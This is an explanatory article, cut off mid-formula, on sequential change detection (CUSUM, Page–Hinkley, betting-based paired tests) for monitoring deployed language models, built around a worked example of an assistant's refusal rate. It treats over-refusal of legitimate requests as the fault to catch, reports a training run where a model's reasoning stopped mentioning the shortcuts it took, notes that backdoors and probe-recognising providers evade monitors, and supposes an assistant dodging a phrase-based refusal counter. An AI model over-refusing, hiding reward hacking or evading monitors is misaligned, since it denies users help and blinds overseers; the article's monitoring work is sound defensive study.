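# Sequential change detection for language model behaviour when the traffic keeps shifting

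## The problem of telling a changed model from changed traffic

Sequential change detection is a branch of statistics for measurements that arrive one at a time and whose distribution may shift at an unknown moment. After each measurement, a rule either raises an alarm or waits for the next one. A good rule raises an alarm soon after a shift and rarely raises a false alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the field to factory quality control, where Shewhart and later Page charted measurements from a production process to catch faults. Later users applied it to epidemics and computer network intrusions.

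According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the most common way to monitor deployed language models is to measure the quality of their outputs, often with a judge, which is a second language model or a classifier that scores them. The scores in order of time form a score stream. A team monitoring this stream wants to know whether its model has changed, but the stream shows only whether the scores have changed, and they can also change when users ask different questions or when the judge itself changes.

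### An assistant that refuses too much

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. A judge checks a random 1,000 of them and marks each one in which the assistant refused a legitimate request. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes. General questions make up 90% of the traffic, and the assistant refuses 1% of them. Medical questions make up the other 10%, and the assistant refuses 11% of those. A typical day's sample therefore contains about 9 refusals among 900 general conversations and 11 among 100 medical ones, for an overall refusal rate of 2%.

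These numbers are invented, but the medical share is plausible. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern health care, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that the share of conversations about health ranged from 5.4% in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil.

Now let the refusal rate rise to 3% on the Monday of the third week. The daily counts might look like this:

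| Refusals per 1,000 scored | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (true rate 2%) | 19 | 23 | 16 | 21 | 27 | 18 | 14 |
| Week 2 (true rate 2%) | 22 | 17 | 31 | 20 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Week 3 (true rate 3%) | 25 | 29 | 22 | 34 | 28 | 37 | 31 |

By Wednesday evening of week 3, the assistant has been refusing 50% more requests than it should for three days, and nobody looking at the table could tell. All three daily counts lie within the previous fortnight's range of 14 to 31, and Wednesday's 22 is close to normal. Chance alone moves a daily count of 20 up or down by four or five, while the change adds only ten. Even at the higher rate, about 15% of days produce 24 refusals or fewer. By Sunday, the week's total of 206, against 138 and 148 in the two weeks before, leaves little doubt, but by then a week at full traffic has produced some 7,000 extra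 refusals in conversations the judge never saw.

### False alarms and delay

The baseline is the distribution of the scores before any change, here a refusal rate of 2%. The change point is the moment the distribution changes, here the start of that third Monday. A false alarm is an alarm before the change point.

The simplest rule raises an alarm on any day with 30 or more refusals. On the counts above, it raises a false alarm on the Wednesday of week 2 and a correct one on the Thursday of week 3. At a steady 2% refusal rate, a count that high occurs about once in 48 days. This expected wait for a false alarm when nothing has changed is called the average run length (ARL). Statisticians usually count it in observations, which makes it 48,000 scored conversations here. The detection delay is the wait from the change point to the alarm. At a 3% refusal rate, slightly more than half of all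 days reach 30 refusals, so the delay averages about two days. The four-day delay in the table was longer than average by chance.

A team that finds a false alarm every seven weeks too frequent can raise the limit to 35. This increases the ARL to about two years, but it also increases the average delay to about five days. Moving the limit always improves one and worsens the other. A rule that combines each day's data with data from previous days, instead of looking at each day alone, can improve both.

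Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the same trade-off between speed and false alarms with a stream whose average shifts, at observation 500, by a tenth of its usual scatter. The shift is invisible in a plot of the data, but their detector, which accumulates evidence over many observations, caught it 60 observations later. Halving the threshold would have made detection faster, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112. Veeravalli and Banerjee ran a different detector on a shift of the same size and needed about 500 observations. A single run is a poor guide to a detector's speed, which is why delay and false alarms are both measured as averages. For the delay, Zhou and colleagues average only over runs in which the alarm comes after the change, so that early alarms don't lower the average.

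False alarms are described by a waiting time, rather than by a probability as in most of statistics, because a monitor has no planned end. To catch a change quickly however late it comes, a detector must stay sensitive indefinitely. Noise will then trigger a false alarm sooner or later, so the useful measure is how often false alarms occur.

### Why a test for one look fails

Repeating an ordinary significance test whenever new scores come in raises the overall chance of a false positive. If a team compares the refusals so far with the expected rate of 2% and tests at the 5% level, that 5% is the chance of a false positive from a single test at a sample size fixed in advance, and each further test adds to it.

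Medical researchers have known for decades how fast the error grows, because they also want to check results before a trial ends. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false positive when a trial compares two equally good treatments and repeats a 5% test at equal intervals. The chance is 14% after five looks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. It grows more slowly than it would for unrelated tests, since each look shares most of its data with the one before, but it never stops growing, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain. This happens because the running average of a stable process fluctuates around its true value. The fluctuations shrink as data accumulate, but the limit of a one-look test shrinks slightly faster, so the average eventually crosses it.

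In the running example, a team that tested after every scored conversation would run its thousandth test on the first day. The medical figures apply only roughly to rare yes-or-no outcomes, but the chance of a false alarm before that evening would be roughly one half.

Software companies encountered the problem of repeated checking in A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, reproduce the dashboard of a test in which both versions were identical. The line still rises above the 95% mark, where a user who stopped early would have declared a winner. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which no attribute had any effect and applied a 5% test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. About 35% of the runs ended with a false finding, compared with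 fewer than 5% for an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds however often people inspect the data. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a rolling version of the ordinary test, applied to judge scores, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

Besides raising false alarms, the repeated test becomes slow to detect real changes, because it pools all data since launch and the old data outweigh the new. After a year at 2%, a full week at 3% raises the overall average to only 2.02%, which is well within its noise. The test is too sensitive at the start and too slow later, when a change is more likely to have happened.

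### Scores that depend on the past

The example so far has treated conversations as independent of one another. The statistician Yao Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that interactions with a deployed language model depend on earlier ones. For example, a user who gets a refusal rephrases the question, and a tool's result becomes part of the next prompt. Xie therefore records each interaction in three parts: the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback from the user, a tool or the environment. A scoring rule, which may take earlier interactions into account, turns this record into a number that represents a property of interest, such as safety or reliability.

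The monitor then computes a running statistic from all scores so far and raises an alarm when the statistic first passes a threshold. The team chooses the threshold to control false alarms while the system stays in its reference state. Mathematicians call the alarm time a stopping time, meaning that whether the alarm goes off at a given moment can depend only on what has happened up to then. The full table shows that week 3 began differently, but on that Monday the only evidence was a value of 25.

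A change in distribution is harder to define when scores depend on the past. A refusal is more likely right after another refusal to the same user, so a short cluster of refusals can be normal. Xie therefore suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the next score given what came before. The article is a position piece with no experiments or recommended detector, so it does not show how well any monitor works.

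The sampling affects how much the dependence matters. In the running example, the judge receives a random one in a hundred conversations, so two neighbouring conversations from the same user rarely both enter the sample. But random sampling doesn't remove the dependence created by causes that affect a whole day. If a flu wave leads many people to ask the assistant the same question, refusals rise together, the daily counts vary more than they would if conversations were independent, and the time between false alarms falls below 48 days.

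### Traffic, system and judge

The flu wave is a case of changed traffic. Traffic means who uses the assistant and what they ask, and it changes all the time. After a new image tool came out in April 2026, multimedia requests grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In France and Czechia the share of messages from users aged 35 or older rose by more than ten percentage points within a year. Traffic can also change when the group of users stays the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people had tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as they had at the start.

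The team usually wants to detect changes in the monitored system, which includes the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tools the model can call and the documents retrieved for its answers. Xie counts the refusal policy among the parts that can drift. Changes can also come from the infrastructure that runs the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists different graphics processors, compiler settings and requests sent to misconfigured servers as things that can alter outputs while the model stays the same.

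A refusal rate can depend heavily on both the model and the traffic. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put the same medical questions to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, two of its predecessors and OpenAI's GPT-5. On three text benchmarks, Fable 5 refused between 12% and 20% of the questions, while the other models refused at most 0.4%. An upgrade from one of the older Claude models would have produced a clear change point. But Fable 5's own refusal rate also ranged from 8.0% on one set of specialist questions with images to 99.4% on a set of rare-disease cases. A monitor that received the first set and then the second would have shown a large jump with no change in the model. These are exam questions and curated cases, so we can infer little from them about the size of such jumps among ordinary users, but a shift in what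 those users ask can change the refusal rate in the same way.

Xie's list of what can drift omits the judge, which Li covers. The judge is often a commercial model that a team reaches over the internet, and its provider can replace the version behind the same name without notice. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) suggests how much a replacement might matter. Three judges graded the same answers from 20 models and ranked the models almost identically, but the most lenient judge graded 0.077 above the overall average of 0.524, and the strictest 0.045 below it. This difference hardly affects a ranking, because a strict judge is strict with every model. In a score stream, however, a switch from the lenient judge to the strict one would look like a sudden loss of quality.

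Three different changes could each produce the 30 refusals in the third week of the table. First, the medical share of the traffic could double to 20% while the assistant behaves exactly as before. The sample would then contain 8 refusals among 800 general conversations and 22 among 200 medical ones. Second, the traffic could stay the same while an update raises the assistant's refusal rate on medical questions from 11% to 21%. The sample would then contain 9 general refusals and 21 medical ones. Third, the traffic and the assistant could both stay the same while a new version of the judge wrongly marks as refusals about one in a hundred of the 980 conversations without one, adding about ten to the usual 20.

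Each case needs a different response. The update probably calls for a rollback, and the judge for a repair that users will never notice. The doubled medical share is harder to classify, because the model has not changed but it now refuses twice as many people with medical questions. A detector that receives only the daily total cannot separate these cases, however well tuned it is. Counting general and medical conversations separately would reveal the shift in traffic, because the assistant would still refuse 11% of medical questions. To reliably tell a stricter judge from a more cautious assistant, the team also needs some conversations for which it already knows the right verdict.

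## Choosing the data to monitor: live traffic, fixed prompts or paired replies

Whether a team can tell a changed assistant from changed traffic depends largely on which prompts it scores. In the running example, the team scores a sample of live conversations. It could instead write a fixed list of prompts and send it to the assistant every night. Or it could send each live prompt to both the current assistant and a pinned reference, which is an earlier version that the team keeps unchanged.

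The table below gives the expected daily counts for these designs in the running example. The fixed list contains 1,000 medical questions, and the assistant refuses 11% of them, the same rate as for its users' medical questions. The last column shows the current assistant's refusals minus the reference's on the same 1,000 live prompts.

| What happens | Live traffic | Fixed medical prompts | Paired replies (difference) |
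|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 110 | 0 |
| Medical share of traffic doubles | 30 | 110 | 0 |
| Update raises medical refusals to 21% | 30 | 210 | 10 |
| Update blocks legal questions (1% of traffic) | 30 | 110 | 10 |
| New judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies | 30 | 119 | 0 |

Monitoring live traffic can't distinguish the four events, but it is the only design that measures what happens to users. The other two miss the extra refusals when the medical share doubles. They can also miss a new trick that spreads among users and gets harmful answers out of the assistant, because the fixed list won't contain it and it may also work on the reference. The team can adjust live counts for shifts between topics, but only between topics it has thought to separate.

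A fixed list lets the team focus on the behaviour that worries it. The jump from 110 to 210 refusals is about ten times the normal variation, so the team can notice it after one night. In the live sample, the same update raises medical refusals from 11 to 21, an increase of only about three times the normal variation. But the medical list misses all the blocked legal questions. Lists also go out of date. One written before ChatGPT's new image tool came out would have missed the growth in multimedia requests that followed.

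Paired replies reveal both updates and cancel the effect of the shift in traffic. They also cancel the new judge's mistakes if the same judge scores both replies and makes the same mistakes on both. The team must keep a reference available, and must generate and score a second reply for every sampled prompt.

### Sending the same prompt every hour

If the team only wants to know whether anything in the system has changed, the prompts don't have to resemble real use. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or piece of a word). They recorded the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) that the models gave to the most likely tokens. Fine-tuning (further training) and most other modifications alter nearly all of a model's weights, so they tend to shift these numbers whatever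 the prompt.

The log-probabilities also fluctuate even when the model has not changed, because a server processes each request together with others and may send the next one to a different graphics processor. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability within each of two sets of responses, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and averages these differences over all tokens.

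Every hour for more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) and compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They flagged a change when the test statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of these were in models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

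The 37 changes are still only suspected because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. When asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. It is therefore unknown how many of the 37 were false alarms, or how many changes the rule missed.

The rule probably missed small changes, because it requires an average shift in log-probability of more than 1.0, and a shift of 1.0 multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 2.7. Comparing each day with the day before can also miss gradual changes. If a provider moves its users to a new model over several weeks, consecutive days may never differ enough to trigger the rule. As an alternative, Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time.

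In the laboratory, a more sensitive test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The experiment measured how well each method distinguished 290 altered versions of five small open models from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, log-probabilities scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a method that compares longer responses scored 0.670. The margin over the algebra questions is within the statistical uncertainty, but log-probabilities are much cheaper. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

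Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the repeated "x" and answer it consistently. Some changes also don't affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens answers at busy times.

### Prompts with a tie for the next token

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest probability of coming next.

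Their sensitivity depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. A model computes a score for every possible token, and the odds between two tokens are e raised to the difference in their scores divided by the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied and a slight change to the model puts one of them ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model now picks that token 50.25% of the time instead of 50%, and it would take hundreds of thousands of requests to detect the difference. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become e to the power of 10, or about 22,000 to 1. The model used to alternate between two answers and now almost always gives the same one, so a handful of requests is enough to detect the change. With an ordinary prompt, one token is already well ahead at low temperature, so the same change has no visible effect.

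Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. The paper attributes them to rounding and to fluctuations on servers. To find them, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced different answers. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. To check for a change, they sent five border inputs three times each and compared the answers with 50 earlier answers to each prompt. On the laboratory scale used above, this method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The closest competitor that also used only output text scored 0.88 and cost $67.

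The researchers then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. This is better evidence than the log-probability study could offer, but it covers only one case. The rule was also slow, because it counted a change only after the new answers had persisted for four days.

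Border inputs for one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for another, so a team has to search for new ones after each major update. Sending only a few requests a day can also miss a fault that affects only part of the traffic. The paper mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a fault that hit requests at random would affect only two or three of the 15 daily requests.

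Neither method shows whether the assistant now refuses more medical questions. Both can also react to changes that no user would notice. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a similar test for resellers of model access, described in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. The test prompts a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours and compares its choices with those of a trusted endpoint. With five questions and 250 requests, it detected most substitutions of one model for another. But for some models, even a minor settings change triggered it, and the test couldn't distinguish a different model from a hidden prompt or an added tool.

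The team in the running example should use these short checks to decide when to run a longer list of behavioural prompts. An unexplained change in the answers to "x" would justify sending the 1,000 medical questions that same evening. With fixed prompts, the team can store the old assistant's answers once, as Miao and colleagues did for their trusted endpoints, and needn't keep the old assistant running.

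### Comparing two replies to the same prompt

Live prompts are new every day, so the reference model must reply to each one. Comparing paired replies is much less noisy because whether an assistant refuses depends mostly on the question, and two identical models will refuse mostly the same prompts. Suppose each refuses 20 of 1,000 prompts and 18 of these are the same. Then each refuses only two prompts that the other answers. The difference between their counts typically varies by about two, whereas the live model's count alone varies by four or five.

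Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test for such pairs that a team can check as often as it likes. The test works like a gambler who bets that the two models differ and starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, it goes through these steps:

1. The reference and the current model each reply, and a scoring function gives each reply a behaviour score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity.
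2. A small neural network, trained only on earlier pairs, converts the two scores into two numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Call them r for the reference and c for the current model.
3. The test multiplies the wealth by the betting score, which is 1 + r − c if the team tolerates no difference at all.
4. If the wealth has reached 20, the test reports a difference. If not, the network trains on the new pair as well, and the next prompt follows.

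When the two models behave identically, r and c are equal on average. The betting score then averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds whatever users ask, because the models behave alike on both medical and general questions.

In the running example, the behaviour score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other reply. Suppose the network has learned to map refusals to −0.35 and other replies to 0.35. A prompt that only the current assistant refuses then multiplies the wealth by 1.7, and one that only the reference refuses multiplies it by 0.3. Prompts that both refuse or both answer leave it unchanged. After the update, the current assistant might refuse 12 prompts that the reference answers, and the reference might refuse two that the current assistant answers. By evening, the wealth has grown to 1.7¹² × 0.3² ≈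 52, more than enough for an alarm. If the share of medical prompts had doubled instead, each assistant might have refused three prompts that the other answered, and the wealth would have fallen to 1.7³ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.13.

This gambler already knew which way to bet, but a real test starts with an untrained network that must first learn from some pairs. A long quiet period is also a problem because the gambler may lose most of the wealth during it and must win it back after a change. The test is therefore better suited to checking a particular update from its release day than to waiting for a change at an unknown time.

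#### Allowing for harmless differences

Almost any update changes some behaviour slightly, and with enough prompts a test with no tolerance would detect it. Richter and colleagues therefore let the user set a tolerance, ε. They define the distance between two models as the largest average r − c that any permitted network could achieve. The test divides every betting score by e^ε. If the true distance is at most ε, then 1 + r − c averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the gambler still can't expect to gain.

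If the permitted network can assign only values between −0.35 and 0.35, a difference of one percentage point in the refusal rate corresponds to a distance of 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. A team that tolerates a difference of this size divides the wealth by e^0.007 for each of the 1,000 prompts, or by about 1,100 over the day. This reduces the wealth from 52 to about 0.05, so there is no alarm.

Pairing cancels traffic shifts completely only if the two models behave the same, so a test that tolerates some difference between them is still partly sensitive to traffic. Suppose the team has accepted an update that refuses 21% of medical questions where the reference refuses 11%. If medical questions make up 10% of traffic, the overall refusal rates differ by one point, which is within the tolerance. If that share doubles, they differ by two points, and the test may raise an alarm although neither model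 has changed.

To choose ε for toxicity, Richter and colleagues measured the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, such as a higher temperature, and got 0.0038. In effect, they treated a change as harmless if it was no larger than the one caused by adjusting those settings.

#### How well the test works

The experiments used Llama 3, Gemma 1.1 and Mistral, small open models of the 2024 generation with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions further from the original.

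They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity. With a tolerance of 0.0038 and up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five versions in every run. One of them, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A team therefore has reason to run the test even after an update that should not affect safety. Larger differences take far fewer prompts to detect. When the researchers compared Llama 3's translations with those of a specialised multilingual model, about 100 prompts were enough in nearly all runs.

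At 1,000 pairs a day, the team in the running example would collect 2,000 to 4,000 pairs in two to four days. This is only a rough guide to how long the team would take to detect a change, because refusals are rarer and less finely graded than toxicity scores.

To measure false positives, Richter and colleagues compared each model with itself, using different random seeds. The test wrongly reported a difference in one of 24 runs (4.2%) for Llama 3 and in none for the other two models. An ordinary test, repeated after every batch of 25 prompts, did so in two of 24 runs (8.3%) for two of the three models. These few runs are consistent with the 5% guarantee, which is derived mathematically. The prompts came from a fixed research collection, so the experiments did not test the method on shifting traffic.

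Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Live prompts will rarely contain the trigger, so both models will look the same.

Other gaps depend on how the team sets up the reference. If an assistant looks things up in a collection of documents, its answers may get worse because someone has added bad documents. If the reference uses the same collection, its answers get worse too, and the fault doesn't show up in the comparison. If it uses an old copy, the fault shows up, but so does every harmless addition. In long conversations, the reference has to continue from replies the current assistant wrote, so a difference that builds up over many turns may partly disappear from the comparison. And if the team rents its model, the provider may retire the old version,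 which would end the comparison.

### Choosing the score

All of these designs depend on a good score. The easiest scores to compute measure style. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary in fictional reviews, news stories and tweets written by language models. A standard statistical test on these features could distinguish several older models. A team could score every reply this way with almost no computing power, but it couldn't tell from a change in vocabulary whether the assistant had become less helpful.

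A judge that looks for refusals measures something closer to what the team cares about, and it doesn't have to be perfect. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to their toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. A scorer that consistently rates too high or too low does little harm in a paired comparison, because the error is similar for both replies. The greater danger is that the score stops reflecting the behaviour it is meant to measure.

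*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of gaming the grading instead of solving the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

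A monitor that counted mentions of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The experiment was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

The same thing could happen in the running example if the team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and then trained the assistant to use them less. The assistant might learn to reply to medical questions with friendly generalities that contain neither these phrases nor an answer. The count would fall on live traffic and on the fixed list, and the paired comparison would show the new version refusing less than the old one. A better score would check whether the user got an answer, and the team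 would keep it out of training. People would also need to read some of the newest replies, because an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies with human labels, can show that the judge has changed but contains no examples of the assistant's new way of avoiding a question.

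## How CUSUM and Page–Hinkley work

Once the team has chosen a score, it needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence over from one observation to the next, unlike the daily limit of 30 refusals. Page proposed it in 1954. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that he was aiming for a scheme that was easy to run and worked well, not one that was provably optimal. Proofs of its optimality followed in 1971 and 1986.

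### Adding up the evidence

Suppose again that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the team wants to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3%. Every reply favours one of these two rates a little. A refusal is 1.5 times as likely at 3% as at 2%, and any other reply is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, times as likely. These quotients are likelihood ratios. If the replies are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is

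ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

where f₀ gives the probability of x under the baseline and f₁ its probability after the change. A refusal therefore adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the evidence for a change, and any other reply subtracts 0.0103.

At a 2% refusal rate, the many small subtractions outweigh the few additions, and the average reply contributes −0.0019. At 3%, it contributes 0.03 × 0.405 − 0.97 × 0.0103 ≈ 0.0022. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation for the changed distribution after the change.

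Let Sₙ be the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of the first n replies, with S₀ = 0. It drifts down before the change and up afterwards, so it is lowest near the change point. CUSUM measures how far the sum has climbed above its lowest value so far:

Wₙ = Sₙ − min(S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ).

Xie and colleagues give an equivalent recursion that needs no stored history:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0.

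Whenever the total would turn negative, it resets to zero. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h.

The table below applies this to the third week of the running example, with h = 11.5. Once a day, the team multiplies the day's refusals by 0.416, subtracts 10.26 and adds the result to the sum, which gives the same result as adding up 1,000 separate steps. The sum rises on days with 25 or more refusals and falls on other days.

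| | Sun (week 2) | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 19 | 25 | 29 | 22 | 34 | 28 | 37 | 31 |
| Day's evidence | −2.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 | −1.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Sum S since launch | −24.7 | −24.6 | −22.8 | −23.9 | −20.0 | −18.6 | −13.5 | −10.9 |
| Lowest S so far | −24.7 | −24.7 | −24.7 | −24.7 | −24.7 | −24.7 | −24.7 | −24.7 |
| CUSUM W | 0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 13.8 |

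The alarm comes on Sunday, after W ends Saturday just below the threshold. In the first two weeks, W never rises above 2.6, even on the Wednesday when 31 refusals triggered the daily limit.

Without the reset, the plain sum S has fallen to −24.7 after two quiet weeks. At 3%, it gains about 2.2 a day, so it would need 11 days just to return to zero. The longer the assistant had behaved well, the longer a change would go unnoticed.

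The last reset also gives an estimate of the change point. W was last at zero on the Sunday evening of week 2, which correctly suggests that the change began on Monday. The data from Monday onward favour 3% over 2% more strongly than the data from any other starting point. The estimate is rarely this accurate. A few high counts just before a change would make it too early, and a few low counts just after would make it too late.

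### The threshold and the delay

The resets divide the stream into separate attempts to reach the threshold. While nothing has changed, each attempt reaches it with a probability of at most e^−h, so a false alarm takes at least e^h attempts on average. Each attempt uses at least one observation, so the ARL is also at least e^h. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proves that this bound holds at every threshold. A team that wants an ARL of at least 100,000 judged conversations, or 100 days, can set h = ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5.

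The delay follows from Wald's identity, a result about sums of independent terms. When a rule stops adding, the expected total equals the average term multiplied by the expected number of terms. After the change, W must climb to 11.5 in steps that average 0.0022, so

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / D = 11.5 / 0.0022 ≈ 5,200 judged conversations, or 5.2 days,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Statisticians call this the first-order delay because it leaves out smaller terms, such as the amount by which the last step overshoots the threshold. Zabolotnii's upper bound allows for that by adding the largest possible step, 0.405, to the threshold. This raises the delay only to about 5,400 conversations.

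The delay grows with the logarithm of the guaranteed ARL, so doubling the ARL adds only about 310 conversations, or a third of a day. Small changes take much longer to detect because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change. For a rise from 2% to 2.5%, the divergence is 0.0006 and the delay is more than 19 days.

The 100-day guarantee is also very cautious here. By a standard approximation, the true ARL at this threshold is more than a century. If the team instead chose h to give CUSUM the same two-year ARL as the limit of 35 refusals a day, CUSUM would detect the change in about three days on average, compared with five for the daily limit.

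### Why CUSUM is hard to beat

In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its worst case, which *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes as the longest average delay possible across all observations that could precede the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when W is zero, because earlier noise has not already raised W towards the alarm threshold.

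Lorden proved that a detector's worst-case delay can fall below ln(ARL)/D only by a fraction that shrinks to zero as the required ARL grows. CUSUM reaches this limit. In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay at any required ARL, not just long ones.

Both results assume that the observations are independent, that the team knows the distributions before and after the change, and that the stream switches from one to the other once and permanently. They also depend on Lorden's definition of delay, which takes the worst case over what might have happened before the change. Pollak later suggested a milder definition that averages over those possibilities. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM is still optimal under Pollak's definition in the limit of rare false alarms.

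#### The cost of an imperfect score

A team rarely knows the exact log-likelihood ratio and usually adds up some other score. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the resulting delay. Let Y be the amount that one observation adds to the sum. It must be negative on average before the change and positive on average afterwards. Now find the positive number ω for which e^(ωY) averages exactly 1 before the change. The information that the score captures per observation is

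I = ω × (average of Y after the change),

and the first-order delay is ln(ARL)/I. For the log-likelihood ratio, ω is 1 and I equals D. For any other score, I is at most D, so the delay grows by a factor of D/I. If the score captures half the available information, detection takes twice as long.

Rescaling the score doesn't shorten the delay. If the team multiplies every score by ten, ω falls to a tenth and I stays the same. Only a score that separates the two situations better can shorten the delay. In Itkin's experiments on hallucinations, the learned score captured less than a quarter of the estimated divergence in its input features, and rescaling its confidence could not recover the rest.

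In the running example, suppose the judge catches every refusal but has also wrongly flagged 1% of the other replies since launch. The flagged share then rises from 2.98% to 3.97% instead of from 2% to 3%. The increase is almost as large, but the wrong flags add noise, so the information per conversation falls from 0.0022 to 0.0015 and the delay grows by 44%, to 7.5 days.

A team can also train a classifier to estimate the log-likelihood ratio. *DeepLLR-CUSUM* tested this approach on computer network data and synthetic changes. The classifier-based detector took 1.2 to 1.3 samples on average to detect a change, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for a CUSUM that assumed normally distributed data, so the simpler detector was only slightly slower.

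### CUSUM for an average, and Page–Hinkley

Many scores are grades rather than yes-or-no verdicts, and the team may simply want to know whether their average has risen. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the usual form of CUSUM for this purpose:

Uₙ = max(0, Uₙ₋₁ + xₙ − μ₀ − K).

Here μ₀ is the baseline mean, and the allowance K is half the smallest shift the team wants to detect quickly. An alarm goes off when U exceeds a threshold H. To detect a fall in the mean, the team runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

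For normally distributed scores with a constant spread, xₙ − μ₀ − K is the log-likelihood ratio apart from a constant factor, so this version is equivalent to the exact one. It also works well for refusals. With μ₀ = 0.02 and K = 0.005, a refusal adds 0.975 and any other reply subtracts 0.025. The addition is 39 times the subtraction, compared with 39.5 times for the exact log-likelihood ratio. The threshold of 11.5 becomes about 28 on this scale, so the alarm goes off when the assistant has produced about 28 more refusals since the last reset than a rate of 25 per thousand would give.

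The Page–Hinkley test uses the same ingredients. It adds up the deviations without resetting,

mₙ = (x₁ − μ₀ − K) + … + (xₙ − μ₀ − K),

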